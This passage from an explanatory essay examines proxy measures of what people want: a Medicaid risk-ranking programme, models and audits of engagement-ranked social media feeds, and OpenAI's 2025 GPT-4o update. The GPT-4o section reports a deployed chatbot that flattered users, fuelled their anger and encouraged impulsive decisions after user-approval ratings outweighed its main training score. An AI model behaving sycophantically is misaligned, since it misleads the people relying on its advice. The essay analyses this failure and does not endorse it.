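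They tested this idea on 9,266 people in Washington State with Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes. All the clinics began by ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group then switched to ranking them by how much the programme would probably reduce that risk. Visits and stays in that group fell by about 1.1 per person per year compared with the other clinics, and the effect was similar across racial groups.

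That is a large improvement, but the clinics were not chosen at random, and several of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme. Only 31% of the patients took part. The reduction among them accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.1 visits, so the rest would have to come from patients who did not take part. That remainder could be due to chance, or the clinics could have differed in some other way. Both groups of clinics also drew their patients from the 30% at highest risk of using hospitals, so sick people who avoid hospitals could still have missed out.

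Sheth and colleagues note that some randomised trials of these programmes found far fewer emergency visits and hospital stays, while others found little or no effect. Because these results are mixed, the 2019 audit's finding that the score passed over sicker Black patients does not show how much their health suffered as a result.

### Clicks in place of wishes

Social media companies face a similar problem, since they can measure what people do on a site more easily than what they get out of it. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and pauses of at least two minutes. This method treats a click as a sign that the user wanted to see the tweet. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a *revealed preference*, and one that a person reports a *stated preference*.

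*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. In the paper's mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side, which keeps scrolling whenever a post hooks it, and a considered side, which decides whether to open the app. The considered side can also decide to leave, but only when the impulsive side isn't hooked.

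Let *v* be the average value of a post while the considered side is still interested, and *W* the value of spending the same time on something else. After each post, the considered side wants to continue with probability *q*. Each post hooks the impulsive side with probability *p*. On average, the user sees

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) posts

and gains

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the user's considered side wants. The second covers the posts the user sees after having had enough, each of which wastes time worth *W*.

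Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. The table compares a feed with two ways of changing it.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per session | Gain to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

In both cases the company sees sessions grow from 10 posts to 14, but the user is better off in one and has lost most of the benefit in the other. The company could not tell these cases apart with more data on session length. If it raised *p* to 0.85, the user's gain would become negative and the user would stop opening the app, so engagement would climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only *p*, the feed with the most engagement leaves the user with no gain.

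The model allows for posts that both hook people and are worth seeing. If *v* rises along with *p*, more engagement at first makes users better off and later makes them worse off. The model cannot show where any real platform is on that path. It also assumes, for simplicity, that the considered side's preferences match what is good for the user. But people who think they ought to spend their evenings reading foreign news, for example, may be wrong about what they would enjoy.

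### The audit of Twitter

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for their study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each participant and the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each one came from.

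The tweets the algorithm selected were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological list. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side.

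Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations more than the chronological ones, but they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm on. So for politics, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted, as the model of impulsive and considered preferences would predict.

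Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, picking the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see out of about 20. This list was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list.

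In their data, the researchers could reduce hostility without showing people more of their own side by putting the less hostile tweets first when a person liked several equally. They chose this rule themselves rather than deriving it from users' answers.

Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether ranking by stated preferences makes feeds one-sided. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults who arranged their own news feeds saw about as much from the other political side as before. Their feeds also resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. In Milli and colleagues' own study, half of the available tweets came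 from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to choose from.

### Experiments with real feeds

Rating 20 tweets in a survey is not much like using Twitter. Researchers have since used browser extensions, without the platforms' permission, to change people's feeds while they scroll.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. A language model identified posts on X, formerly Twitter, that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules. For a week during the 2024 election campaign, a browser extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Of the 1,256 participants, those who saw fewer of the posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards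 the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain and could be close to zero.

Neither change significantly affected how much people used X. The hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts got more than non-political ones. A company might therefore lose little by removing the hostile posts.

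In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for about six months. Some favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. On average, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, whereas it has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

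Participants also rated their experience of social media slightly lower, by 0.04 standard deviations. The ranking that added news produced the largest drops in both polarisation and ratings. The project's blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that reading more about political opponents may be depressing, or that the rankings needed more testing with users. Another ranking, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced polarisation almost as much without a significant fall in ratings.

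So a platform would build a different feed depending on whether it aimed for engagement, satisfaction or less hostility between parties. As with the two plans for creating jobs, better data could not settle which goal matters more.

### The chatbot that agreed with everyone

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. According to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

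OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful, and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with made-up numbers shows how adding a useful score can make a flattering answer beat a frank one. A user asks about a weak business plan. On the main score, a frank answer gets 8 points and a flattering one gets 6. Of the users who press a feedback button, 60% would approve of the frank answer and 80% of the flattering one. If the approval rate is worth up to 5 points, the frank answer wins by 11 to 10. If it is worth up to 15, the flattering answer wins by 18 to 17. Approval contains real information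 in both cases, but in the second it outweighs the main score.

OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on standard sets of questions, but none of them measured flattery specifically. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with usage and which of two answers people preferred, so it could not reliably show that those ratings were a bad proxy.

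Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". The company had to decide whether their unease pointed to a real problem, and it relied on the favourable numbers instead. It soon admitted that this was a mistake, though the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

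OpenAI had already published rules against its models flattering users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it intended. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). If a user asks about a business plan, a thumbs-up records how they feel on reading the answer, but not how the plan turns out.

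OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let some volunteers try new versions early. These changes address the cause by adding evidence that does not depend on users' immediate approval. The company published no figures for how much flattery the update had added or how much of it came from the feedback buttons, so outsiders could not check its explanation.

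The mistake lasted days, whereas Robodebt lasted years. OpenAI was watching how people used the model, still had the old version, and could restore it without anyone's permission. Its account does not show what happened to people who acted on the model's advice in the meantime.

### Mistake or business decision?

These explanations all assume that the controller wanted to serve people but misunderstood them. A company may instead know that its proxy is poor and keep it because it is profitable. Kleinberg and colleagues call this a natural explanation for unsatisfying platforms, which can earn more from advertising when people stay longer. They leave the profit motive out of their model to show that harm can arise without it.

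The evidence on motives is mixed. The health score's maker had a defensible reason to predict costs, because hospitals ran the programmes partly to save money, and it worked on a correction when it learned of the bias. OpenAI withdrew an update that had done well with users, although by then the update's flattery had also drawn embarrassing news coverage.

Stray and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the view that platforms have tuned their feeds perfectly for profit. Their rankings cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, as one would expect if those companies were already maximising it. But time on X rose by 19 seconds, so X was apparently making its users' feeds more divisive than it needed to in order to keep them on the site. These figures cover only desktop computers, and time on a site is not the same as revenue, so they do not rule out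 a profit motive.

### When a whole platform changes

Most audits compare individuals on a platform that otherwise stays the same, which can hide effects that build up over time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching the other way barely changed opinions.

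The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off, so their chronological feeds still contained some of what it had recommended. A large 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram had found that switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but the algorithm could have influenced those attitudes before it was switched off. The difference may also exist because the people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of users, were easier to influence.

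The same process could have affected the audit of Twitter. Milli and colleagues compared the tweets the algorithm selected with the latest tweets from accounts that people followed, but the algorithm had probably suggested some of those accounts. Writers may also have learned from the algorithm's choices which tweets spread. If so, the tweets in the chronological list were already angrier than they would have been without the algorithm, and the audit underestimated the algorithm's effect.

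Only a few thousand people were using the new rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, so politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a whole platform adopts such a ranking, because writers would then gain readers by being constructive. Writers might also learn to imitate whatever the software counts as constructive, much as Kentucky's teachers adjusted to the state's tests. To find out how writers respond, a platform would have to change the ranking for everyone in some places but not in others, then wait for writers to notice.
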